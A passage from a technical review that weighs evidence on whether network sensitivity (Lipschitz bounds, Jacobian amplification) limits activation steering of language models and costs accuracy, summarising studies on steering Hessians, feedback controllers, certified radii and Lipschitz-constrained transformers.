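where s is how fast the loss falls at first and c is its curvature along v. If s is negative for some input, steering goes the wrong way from the start. If s and c are positive, the loss falls until α = s/c and is back at its original value at 2s/c. With s = 1 and c = 1, any strength below 2 helps. With c = 10, only strengths below 0.2 do.

Suppose the later layers amplify every change twice as much. Then s doubles and c quadruples, which halves the range of useful strengths. But the largest possible reduction in the loss, s²/(2c), stays the same, and half the strength now has the same effect as before. Uniform amplification therefore means the strength has to be set more precisely, but it doesn't make steering weaker or move more inputs in the wrong direction. Uneven amplification is a bigger problem, because every input gets the same vector even if the later layers amplify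 different directions for different inputs.

### Sensitivity from layer to layer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared sensitivity with steering effect at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. The prompts came from five families, including arithmetic ("2 + 5 =") and sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,"). For sequences, the steering vector was the average activation on prompts with the answer "November" minus the average on the rest. The steering effect was the rise in the probability of "November" when Billa added this vector to the activations on the other prompts. To measure sensitivity, Billa made ten random changes to the activations, each 1% as long as the activation, and divided the resulting change in the model's token scores by the length of the activation change.

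Steering worked best where sensitivity was low. The rank correlation between steering effect and sensitivity was −0.73 or stronger in every family, and −0.71 when Billa pooled all 130 layer-family combinations. This seems to support premise 3, but depth could also explain the correlation. Steering effects generally grow towards the later layers, and for arithmetic, sensitivity fell steadily from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24. If two quantities correlate with depth at 0.84 and −0.84, they will correlate with each other at −0.71 even if nothing else connects them.

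The way Billa measured sensitivity could also produce some of the trend. The residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth, and because of the normalisation before the output, a change of fixed size has less effect on a longer vector. Sensitivity per unit of length can therefore fall from layer to layer even if a change of 1% of the vector's length always has the same effect.

Billa corrected for depth only when testing a different predictor, so the pooled correlation of −0.71 doesn't show whether sensitivity predicts anything beyond depth. Results on the arithmetic prompts suggest that it might. Steering raised the target's probability by 0.130 at layer 23 and 0.120 at layer 24, but had almost no effect at layer 25, the last. Depth alone would predict a strong effect there, but sensitivity jumped to 1,469, which is consistent with the weak effect. However, this is only one layer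 in one model family, and Billa found other signs that Gemma's last layer represents information differently from the rest.

The paper's main predictor of the steering effect is alignment with the output. To measure it, Billa applied the model's output projection, which normally turns the final activations into token scores, to each layer's activations and recorded how often the correct answer scored highest. This rate correlated with the steering effect at 0.78 across layers and families, and still at 0.51 with depth held constant.

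Alignment also predicted which concepts could be steered. Across 24 families with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", the correlation between a family's highest alignment at any layer and its best steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Families that score near zero on both measures account for part of this relationship. Among families with an alignment above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three.

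The effect of a steering vector depends on which tokens the output projection makes more likely in response to it. When Billa passed the vector for odd and even numbers through the projection, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than "odd", and steering with that vector did almost nothing. In a demonstration on prompts about London, adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method at layer 13, in the middle of the model, left the text unchanged.

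A layer can contain the information needed for steering even if steering there does not work. In the five original families, a trained classifier could separate target prompts from the others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect on the target. Random changes at poorly aligned layers still moved the scores a great deal, so the later layers were passing changes on, but not to the intended token.

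Billa also sorted the failures in three model families by type. Failures with high sensitivity, which the paper labels "chaotic regime", made up 10% to 27% of the total. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90%, the activation pointed away from the steering direction. Billa attributes this to the model not representing the concept for that prompt. Even if sensitivity caused every "chaotic regime" failure, it would explain only a minority of all failures.

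### The steering Hessian

Layers differ in many ways besides sensitivity, so comparing directions within one layer is a cleaner test. Azizi and colleagues did this using the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the steering vector. Their loss is the negative log probability of a single token at the start of the reply, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, averaged over inputs. At strength α, the Hessian is

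α² E[JᵀCJ + R]

where E is the average over inputs and J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the token scores. C is the covariance matrix of the model's token probabilities, and R comes from the curvature of the later layers. If the first term dominates, as the paper says it typically does, the loss curves most along directions in which the later layers turn a small change into a large change in the scores.

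Curvature depends on the model's certainty as well as on amplification, because the covariance C is small when one token has almost all the probability, as in the feedback loop that Jones studied. If only two tokens are possible, the same amplification produces 25 times as much curvature when they are equally likely as when one has a probability of 0.99.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at three layers each, on four behaviours:

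- writing with positive sentiment,
- correcting a user's misconceptions,
- replying respectfully to provocation,
- refusing harmful requests.

This gave 36 conditions. In each one, they estimated the 15 directions with the strongest curvature, kept only the part of the steering vector along them, and rescaled it. Steering with this rescaled part reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, on 53% to 100% of inputs.

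That result is weaker than it sounds, because random directions also had reversal rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and 19 of the 36 rates for the sensitive directions were no higher than 86%. The definition of a reversal may explain this. It compares the probabilities of the target token and an opposing token after steering, without subtracting the difference before steering, so a model that already favoured the opposing token would count as reversed even if steering did nothing. The clearest cases are two behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, correcting misconceptions and refusing harmful requests, where the rate was 99% or 100% at every layer.

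Azizi and colleagues got better evidence by subtracting the sensitive component from the steering vector. This component is 10% to 22% as long as the vector, which is 1% to 5% of its squared length. They had the models write 50 replies per condition and scored the replies with automatic classifiers. The cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 conditions. At one layer of Mistral-7B, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1.

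Some of the original vectors had the opposite of their intended effect. A vector meant to strengthen refusals in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. Reversing the sign of the original vector did not match this increase. For misconceptions, the original vector made the models less honest, and the benefit of the cleaned one was mostly that it reduced this loss.

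On Llama-3.1-8B, the cleaned vector shifted the model's token probabilities only a quarter to a third as much as the original vector did. The paper also reports that the sensitive component alone shifted them about as much as the full vector. However, the component was scaled up for that comparison from only 16% of the full vector's length, so the result exaggerates its share of the effect.

Three choices limit how far the Hessian results generalise. First, the loss depends on a single token, which for refusal was "I", a word that also begins many replies that aren't refusals. When the researchers used six to eight tokens for each side on one task, the sensitive directions changed, with an average overlap of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the cleaned vector worked about as well. Second, they estimated each Hessian from only 12 prompts and don't know whether the directions carry over to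 other kinds of prompt. Third, the estimates are for a steering strength of 1, but the models wrote their replies at strengths of 3 to 5, where a local approximation is less reliable.

The removal experiment still supports a limited version of premise 3, in which a fixed vector works worse if part of it lies along directions that the model amplifies strongly. It doesn't show that a model that amplifies more overall is harder to steer. Doubling every entry of J would quadruple the first term of the Hessian without changing which directions are most sensitive, so the method would remove the same component.

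### Nearly linear layers and planned corrections

Azizi and colleagues attribute the reversals to J varying erratically from input to input. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, found that the Jacobians of individual layers are fairly consistent across inputs. They computed the Jacobian of each layer of Gemma-2-2B at 50 different inputs and scored how well the directions it stretches most matched across inputs, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers. For prompts on a single topic, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. Three other models showed similar patterns.

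The two papers can both be right, because J combines all the layers after the steered one, and modest differences between single layers can build up. A nearly linear map can also be sensitive to its input. For example, a map that doubles one coordinate and halves the other is linear, but it amplifies changes in the first coordinate. Linearity helps a controller by making effects predictable, since the same push has nearly the same effect whatever the input.

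Skifstad and colleagues exploit this with a linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering. It assumes that a deviation δ from the desired activations changes from layer k to the next by

δ(k+1) = A(k)δ(k) + u(k)

where A(k) is the layer's Jacobian and u(k) is the correction. The regulator chooses corrections that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared corrections. It works backwards from the last layer, so each correction allows for what the later layers will do to it.

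If the state is a single number, the weights are equal, and the layer multiplies a deviation δ by 1.5, the best last correction is −0.75δ, which leaves a deviation of 0.75δ. If the layer multiplies δ by 0.5, the best correction is −0.25δ. Amplification therefore requires a larger correction, as in the simpler systems of the previous section, but doesn't make correction impossible.

To steer a behaviour, the method measures how far the current activation z extends along the steering direction v, which has length 1, and compares this with a target β. It then adds

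(β − v·z)Kv

where K is a matrix computed in advance from the Jacobians. An input that is already at the target gets no push, and one beyond it gets pushed back, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every input equally. Because the Jacobians are similar across inputs, the researchers compute K once per layer and reuse it for every token.

They also derived a bound on the error. It depends on products of the matrices A − K, which describe how deviations grow with the controller switched on. In the example with one number, using K = 0.75 at every layer reduces the growth factor from 1.5 to 0.75. After 20 layers, a deviation is then 0.3% of its original size instead of more than 3,000 times as large. The bound also includes the curvature of each layer, because a correction based on a linear approximation is inaccurate where the layer is nonlinear. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the measured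 error stayed within the bound. However, the researchers estimated the curvature from sample runs, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold for every input.

The main tests were reducing toxic text and giving truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. These are results without and with steering:

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity with toxicity steering | Truthfulness score | Knowledge test with truthfulness steering |
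|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.2% → 0.2% | 9.0 → 12.3 | 49 → 68 | 52% → 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.1% → 0.1% | 6.7 → 8.4 | 46 → 64 | 65% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3% → 0.1% | 8.3 → 9.0 | 53 → 76 | 79% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.7% → 0.2% | 8.6 → 8.8 | 55 → 85 | 83% → 75% |

Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to another model, so a rise suggests less natural writing. The truthfulness score combines the shares of truthful and informative answers. The knowledge test, MMLU, is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Toxicity steering barely affected MMLU scores, but steering for truthfulness lowered them by 7 percentage points in each of the two larger Qwen models. Fluency suffered most in Qwen2.5-3B, where toxicity steering raised perplexity from 9 to 22.

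A comparison with a simpler controller suggests that using the Jacobians helps. The simpler controller had the same targets but responded only to errors, without predicting how the layers would transform its corrections. On Llama-3.2-1B, both cut toxic outputs from 4.4% to 0.04%, but perplexity rose from 9 to 12 with the regulator and to 192 with the simpler controller.

The regulator also seems to tolerate a wider range of strengths, but part of this is a matter of units. On highly toxic prompts, Skifstad and colleagues varied the target strength for Llama-3-8B and measured variety as the share of word pairs in the output that were distinct:

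| Controller and strength | Toxic outputs | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40% | 0.69 |
| simpler controller, 1 | 2.7% | 0.54 |
| regulator, 2 | 3.7% | 0.58 |
| simpler controller, 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.27 |
| regulator, 2.5 | 1.3% | 0.55 |

The regulator needs about twice the simpler controller's nominal strength for a similar effect, and at that level of effect the two produce similarly varied text. They differ only when they push toxicity close to zero, where the simpler controller's text becomes very repetitive and the regulator's does not.

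### Feedback from layer to layer

The simpler controller belongs to a family that Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) introduced to activation steering in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. They treat the average difference between the desired and current activations at layer k as an error, e(k). Ordinary steering adds a multiple of this error to the activations, which makes it a proportional controller.

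A proportional controller generally leaves some error when a disturbance persists. Suppose each layer multiplies the remaining error by a and adds a disturbance of 1, and the controller removes half the error before each layer. The error settles at 1/(1 − a/2), which is 2 for a = 1 and 4 for a = 1.5. Amplification therefore increases the remaining error, though removing all the error before each layer would reduce it to 1 in both cases.

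Nguyen and colleagues add two terms to the correction:

u(k) = P·e(k) + I·(e(0) + … + e(k−1)) + D·(e(k) − e(k−1))

The second term adds up past errors, so a persistent error produces an ever larger correction. This removes the part of the leftover error that steering can affect, but tends to overshoot. The third term responds to how quickly the error is changing and reduces the overshoot. This pattern appeared in an untrained 150-layer network and in the trained model Qwen2.5-3B.

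They also proved a condition for stability without the third term. Let M be the most that any layer's averaged Jacobian can stretch an error. If P is 0.9, the condition comes to

M(0.1 + I) < 1

With M = 1.5, the condition allows values of I up to 0.56. With M = 3, I must stay below 0.24, and with M = 10 or more, no positive value satisfies the condition. More amplification therefore narrows the range of controller settings that the condition guarantees to be stable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a controller that violates it may still be stable.

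In tests on 1,000 prompts, the full controller cut toxic outputs from 4.2% to 0.5% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% on Llama-3-8B. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 0.7% and 1.2%, so the differences between the two methods were within the reported uncertainty. The controller raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6% to 9% and lowered MMLU scores by 1 to 2 percentage points. When Skifstad and colleagues tested the method themselves, it reduced toxic outputs to 0.9% and 0.7% on the same two models but had no benefit on Qwen2.5-14B.

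This method uses feedback only while the steering vectors are being computed. It averages the errors over a set of training prompts, then applies the same vectors to every new input. It can therefore correct a bias that most inputs share, but it can't detect when a particular input's activations are moving the wrong way. The regulator can detect this because it measures each input's activations as the model runs.

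### Comparing models that differ only in amplification

None of these four studies varies amplification in otherwise matched models and then measures steerability. Billa compares layers, Azizi and colleagues compare directions, and the other two compare controllers. Comparing models within a study doesn't isolate the effect of sensitivity, because the models also differ in size, training and design.

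Billa's results for five sizes of Pythia come closest to a matched comparison. Alignment was high enough for steering in 5 of 23 two-answer families in the 160-million-parameter model and in 9 of 23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But the average steering effect was about the same in the largest model as in the 410-million-parameter model, and Billa didn't report how overall sensitivity changed with size.

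Researchers could run a matched test by training several copies of one model with different penalties on how much their layers stretch small changes, keeping the copies that perform equally well, and building a steering vector for each. They would have to tune the steering strength separately for each copy. Otherwise, a copy with more amplification could seem harder to steer only because the same strength overshoots. If its only drawback were a narrower range of useful strengths, the cause could be uniform amplification, which a lower strength corrects. Premise 3 would gain real support if steering also moved more inputs the wrong way, or if the same change in behaviour reduced fluency more even at the best strength.

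## What Lipschitz bounds cost in accuracy

Premise 4 of the tradeoff argument is that removing a network's sensitivity also removes its capability. One way to test this is to build networks with a small Lipschitz bound L, which limits how sensitive they can be, and measure how well they perform.

### The certified radius

A bound on the scores also gives a guarantee about the decision. If an input changes by a length r, the list of class scores moves by at most Lr. The margin is the difference between two entries of that list, and it changes most when one entry falls and the other rises by the same amount. In that case, it changes by √2 times the length of the move. The margin therefore falls by at most √2·L·r, and the predicted class stays the same for every change shorter than

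margin / (L√2)

This length is the certified radius. It resembles the margin divided by the slope at the image, but it uses a limit on the slope everywhere, so it never overestimates the distance to the boundary. Anyone who knows L can compute the radius from a single run of the network, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). The tutorial compares two networks at one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 removed it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24.

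A certificate guarantees that a network's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The accuracy under the worst possible attack of that size lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

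### Every bounded classifier has a 1-Lipschitz twin

Dividing all the scores of an L-Lipschitz classifier by L gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier that makes the same decisions. The certified radius also stays the same, because the margin and the Lipschitz bound are both divided by L. For example, a margin of 10 with a bound of 1,000 gives a radius of 0.007, and so does a margin of 0.01 with a bound of 1.

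*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) credits this rescaling argument to *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune et al., 2021). The argument applies to every ordinary feed-forward network, since each has a finite Lipschitz constant. Standard attention layers have no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs, but they have one on any bounded region, such as the set of possible images.

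A Lipschitz bound alone therefore does not rule out any decision boundary, so the simplest version of premise 4 is false for classifiers. But the twin is exactly as easy to fool as the original. Any loss of accuracy must come from requiring large radii, or from how people build and train networks with verifiable bounds.

### Building blocks that lose slope

Rescaling a finished network is of little practical use because nobody knows its exact Lipschitz constant, and the product of its layers' bounds is usually far above the true value. The usual approach is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz from the start, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. This works well only if the layers' slopes come close to the limit of 1. If the network's true slope is much smaller than 1, the margins are small and the certified radii are smaller than they need to be.

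With ReLU layers, bounding the norm of each weight matrix can prevent a network from computing functions that satisfy the overall Lipschitz bound. For example, suppose a network has to compute |x| from a single number x, using weight matrices of norm at most 1. The hidden layer can hold x/√2 and −x/√2. ReLU sets the negative one to zero, so the output layer can recover only |x|/2, which has half the slope that the bound allows. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) replaces ReLU with sorting. Sorting the same two numbers gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the output layer can recover exactly |x| by dividing their difference by √2. Sorting also suits isometric networks because it preserves the length of small changes at almost every input.

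Sorting networks can provably approximate every 1-Lipschitz function when the size of a change is measured by the largest change to any one input. Brau and colleagues note that this result doesn't immediately carry over to ordinary (Euclidean) length, which the certified radius uses.

Residual connections let a ReLU network avoid losing slope. For example, the residual layer x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that networks made of such layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The loss of slope is therefore a problem with particular designs, not with ReLU itself.

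### The loss sets much of the price

Dividing a trained network's scores by L doesn't change its decisions, but dividing them during training changes what the network learns. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the loss on an image with margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is negative if the answer is wrong. Training pushes the margin up with strength 1/(1 + e^m).

In a 1-Lipschitz network, a correctly classified image 0.5 from the decision boundary has a margin of at most 0.71. At that margin, the size of the loss gradient is still 0.33, compared with 0.67 for an image equally far on the wrong side. Most images are soon classified correctly, so much of the training goes into enlarging margins that are already positive, even at the expense of correcting the remaining errors. Multiplying the scores by 32 almost eliminates the gradient for the correctly classified image, and training then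 concentrates on the errors.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, measured the effect with 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Accuracy | Under attacks of length 0.5 | Certified at radius 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
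| unconstrained, ordinary training | 93.0% | 0.3% | none |
| unconstrained, adversarial training | 87.0% | 61.9% | none |

The rescaling argument shows that the five bounded networks could all have represented the same decision boundaries, so the 25-point difference in accuracy between L = 1 and L = 128 comes from training. The network with the tightest bound is worse than the one with L = 4 in every column, so some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from a tight bound is due to a badly chosen scale.

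Above L = 4, these results show a tradeoff, with accuracy rising and robustness falling as L increases. At L = 128, the network still withstands the attack on a third of the images, but almost none have a certificate, even for a much smaller radius. This suggests that the network's actual slopes are well below its bound. Adversarial training gives a better combination of accuracy and measured robustness than any of the bounds, although it provides no guarantee and still lowers accuracy by 6 points.

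Chiron and colleagues also found a way to set L without trying many values. After each pass through the data, they calculate the number T they must divide the scores by to make the network's confidence match its accuracy, then replace L with L/T. This tightens the bound if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, with an accuracy of 86.6%. With only 1,000 training images, it settled at about 5, so the right bound depends on how much the network can learn from its data.

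### Data with fragile features

Even a perfect training method might have to give up some accuracy if the most informative features of the data are also the easiest to alter. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed such a case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each example has a label of 1 or −1, and one feature equals the label 95% of the time. Suppose 10,000 weaker features each equal 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

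Averaging the weak features reduces the noise to 0.01 and gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the sign of their average, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this example, any classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data is at most 19% accurate under attack.

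The result depends on how one limits the attacker. Here the limit applies to each feature separately, and shifting all the weak features by 0.06 produces a total change of length 6. If the limit applied to total length, as it does for certified radii, the averaging classifier would usually be more robust than the one that uses the strong feature, because inputs are typically 3 away from its boundary and only 1 away from the other's. So this example doesn't show that a Lipschitz bound measured in ordinary length reduces accuracy.

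Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image datasets don't force such a choice. They found that images with different labels were further apart than twice the usual attack size. If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can score an image by subtracting its distance to its own class from its distance to the other class and halving the result. This score is 1-Lipschitz and at least r at every example, so the classifier is perfectly accurate and no change smaller than r to an example can alter its prediction. They concluded that the tradeoff seen in practice comes from current training methods.

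Their argument shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that a network can learn it from a limited number of examples. The score uses distances to all images of each class, including ones nobody has collected.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, found a cost that comes from the size of the network. They considered networks that fit noisy training data so closely that they partly memorise the noise. For n examples with d numbers each, a network with p parameters that does this must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

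√(nd/p)

Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the number of values in each example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 50,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 55 to fit these images, one with 10 million would need about 4, and one with 154 million could have a Lipschitz constant of about 1.

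The formula follows from a counting argument. When the data dimension d is large, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on most of the data, so it is unlikely to match random labels. The chance that one fixed function matches n random labels is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so at least one of these functions is likely to match the labels only if p is at least nd/L².

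The claim that such functions are nearly constant relies on a condition called isoperimetry, whose role *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains in detail. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this condition and proves a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of only about √(n/p), without the factor d. Fitting photographs smoothly could therefore require far fewer than nd parameters.

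Rescaling doesn't get around this law, because Bubeck and Sellke measure fit by squared error. If the labels are 1 and −1, dividing the outputs by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but ruins the fit. Their law also concerns training data rather than new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) began to connect the two, which Bubeck and Sellke had named as an open problem. It shows that a smooth function that fits noisy labels too closely has a larger error under small attacks on new data than on the training data.

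If the law describes real networks well, a network with a low Lipschitz constant can still do the same things, but it has to be larger.

### ImageNet and the effect of scale

The largest test so far is *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which trained 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters. Their weight matrices stay orthogonal throughout training, not just at initialisation. An ordinary gradient step would break orthogonality, so each update multiplies the matrix by a small rotation instead. Calculating the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute, but the updates are so small that the first few terms of its series are usually enough. Once per pass through the data, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

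The network must also combine information from neighbouring pixels without stretching or shrinking anything. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that treats each channel separately avoids stretching and shrinking only if it shifts the whole image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Its nonlinearity takes the absolute value of three quarters of the units, which preserves the length of small changes.

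ImageNet is a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For comparison, the table includes the usual accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unconstrained | 26 million | about 76% | none |
| LipNeXt, trained for a small radius | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% at radius 0.14 |
| LipNeXt, trained for a large radius | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% at radius 1 |

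Accuracy is thus at least 19 points lower with the guarantee, even with almost 80 times as many parameters. The radii are also small. A change of length 1, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by less than one of the 256 brightness levels. The loss of accuracy has been shrinking, however. At the small radius, the best earlier network in the comparison that used no generated images had 49.3% accuracy and 37.6% certified accuracy.

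Larger networks did better, as the law of robustness would suggest. On a subset of 400 classes, widening the layers to increase the size from 64 million to 1 billion parameters raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. With the size fixed at 1 billion parameters, changing the depth from 8 to 128 layers changed the results by only about 2 points. Ordinary networks also improve with size, so this trend alone doesn't show that the gap will close.

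On CIFAR-10, a Lipschitz-constrained network has nearly matched the accuracy of an ordinary network of modest size. A LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters, trained with additional computer-generated images, reached 92.7% accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. The unconstrained 18-layer network of Chiron and colleagues had 93.0% accuracy and almost no robustness. The extra images mattered much. Without them, a model half the size reached 85.0% accuracy, and enlarging the network raised accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy on this dataset.

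They also warn that a certificate's proof assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round. One team found flaws in a published certification program that let it certify a model on 98% of handwritten digits, even though most of the digits had adversarial inputs within the certified radius. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, so its guarantee depends on rounding throughout the calculation as well as on the mathematics.

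### Language models with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested language models with 145 million parameters on text from the internet. They removed the normalisation layers, which have no useful Lipschitz bound, and changed the scaling of attention. They also replaced each residual connection with a weighted average of the signal and the layer's result. After every training step, they limited the largest singular value of each weight matrix. A looser limit gives the whole model a larger bound:

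| Limit on each matrix | Bound for the whole model | Next tokens predicted correctly | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| none, standard design | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 had an average loss of 5.05, much worse than the standard model's 3.28. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 156 and 27 equally likely tokens, respectively. The model with a limit of 16 matched the standard model but needed four times as much training text. Its Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee, because a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of less than 10⁻²⁶³.

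These figures are weaker evidence for premise 4 than they first seem. By the rescaling argument, the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ can be turned into a 1-Lipschitz model that ranks the tokens in the same order and so also predicts 39.5% of them correctly. The rescaled model would be useless for generating varied text, because its scores would be so close together that every token would be about equally likely. The scale of the scores matters more for a language model than for a classifier, because a language model needs good probabilities as well as a good first choice. Even so, the drop to 21% measures how much accuracy is lost by keeping a small bound at every layer with this method, and doesn't show that every accurate model must be extremely sensitive.

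On an easier task, predicting Shakespeare's text, a Lipschitz bound did not reduce accuracy. A three-layer model with a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published model twice as deep. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the published model may not have been carefully tuned.

### Why the bounds become so large

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the two rules that give bounds for whole networks. The bounds of successive layers multiply, and those of parallel paths add up. Both rules assume the worst case.

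For example, suppose a residual layer adds −x/2 to its input x. Its output is x/2, so the layer halves any change in its input. The rule for parallel paths adds the Lipschitz constants of the two paths regardless of sign, which gives a bound of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. After 24 such layers, the calculated bound is about 17,000, while the network shrinks every change to less than a ten-millionth of its original size.

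The weighted average that Newhouse and colleagues use avoids this growth as long as each layer's own bound is at most 1. With a limit of 16 on each matrix, however, a fully connected layer can have a bound of about 227, because it contains two matrices. The bound for an attention layer also depends on how large the activations could get, which is again calculated from the worst case at every earlier layer. Over 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was only 160, about a thousandth of the largest in the standard model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case, but they did not measure its true sensitivity, so nobody knows how far below the bound of 10²⁶⁴ it is.

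### Two image classifiers with equal accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues also compared two small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Both had an accuracy of about 45%, but their Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,619. These bounds use a vector's length divided by the square root of its number of entries. With ordinary Euclidean length, the bounds are about 0.9 and 435.

The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as attacks got larger. Its average confidence in the correct class started lower but fell more slowly. Some of the 500-fold difference between the bounds may therefore reflect smaller scores, but smaller scores alone cannot explain the difference in accuracy under attack. This is direct evidence against premise 4, since the less sensitive network was no less accurate. However, 45% is a low accuracy for this dataset, and a smaller bound might reduce accuracy in networks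 that perform better.

The two networks also had different training algorithms. The more robust one used Muon, whose updates to a weight matrix never have a singular value above the step size η. With weight decay, which multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη at each step, this keeps the largest singular value from growing past 1/λ. AdamW, the more common algorithm, has no such limit. Across 2,400 training runs on images and Shakespeare's text, networks trained with Muon reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound. As with the choice of loss function, a better training method reduced the apparent drop in accuracy.

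### Attention layers that never expand a change

Standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound because each attention score is a product of two tokens' activations. Doubling all the activations makes the scores four times as large, so the layer's response can get steeper without limit. Furuya and colleagues designed an attention layer that avoids this problem for inputs in a bounded region. It changes a token x to

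x − η · (weighted average of Ay over the other tokens y)

where A is a learned matrix and the weights are largest for the tokens with the largest x·Ay.

This update is one step of gradient descent on a convex function, which curves upwards or is flat in every direction. As at the edge of stability, the step multiplies a small change along a direction with curvature c by 1 − ηc, so it doesn't lengthen any change if ηc is at most 2. The curvature here is at most the largest squared length of Ay, so setting η to at most 2 divided by that value makes the layer 1-Lipschitz in x.

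Furuya and colleagues proved that transformers made of these layers can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the token and C-Lipschitz in the rest of the text, for any chosen C. The sensitivity bound therefore doesn't prevent this architecture from approximating single-output functions that satisfy the bound.

How restrictive the bound is depends on C. The theorem measures a change in the text by the average distance its tokens move, so replacing one token in 1,000 changes the text by only a thousandth of the distance between the two tokens. Yet a single "not" can reverse the right answer. To allow this, C has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. The task itself requires some sensitivity, just as a classifier's scores have to change somewhere between two classes.

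The theorem is about what such a network can represent, not what it can learn, and it doesn't cover networks with several outputs, such as a score for every token. Furuya and colleagues add that the largest permitted η is hard to calculate in practice. According to Brau and colleagues, no one has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

### A norm limit in large language models

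Some large models already limit how much one of their components can amplify a signal, because this makes training more stable. Hyper-connections extend residual connections by keeping several parallel copies of the residual stream and mixing them at every layer with a learned matrix. They improve performance, but the repeated mixing can make signals explode or vanish. *mHC* (DeepSeek, 2025) attributes severe training instability to this and proposes a constraint to prevent it.

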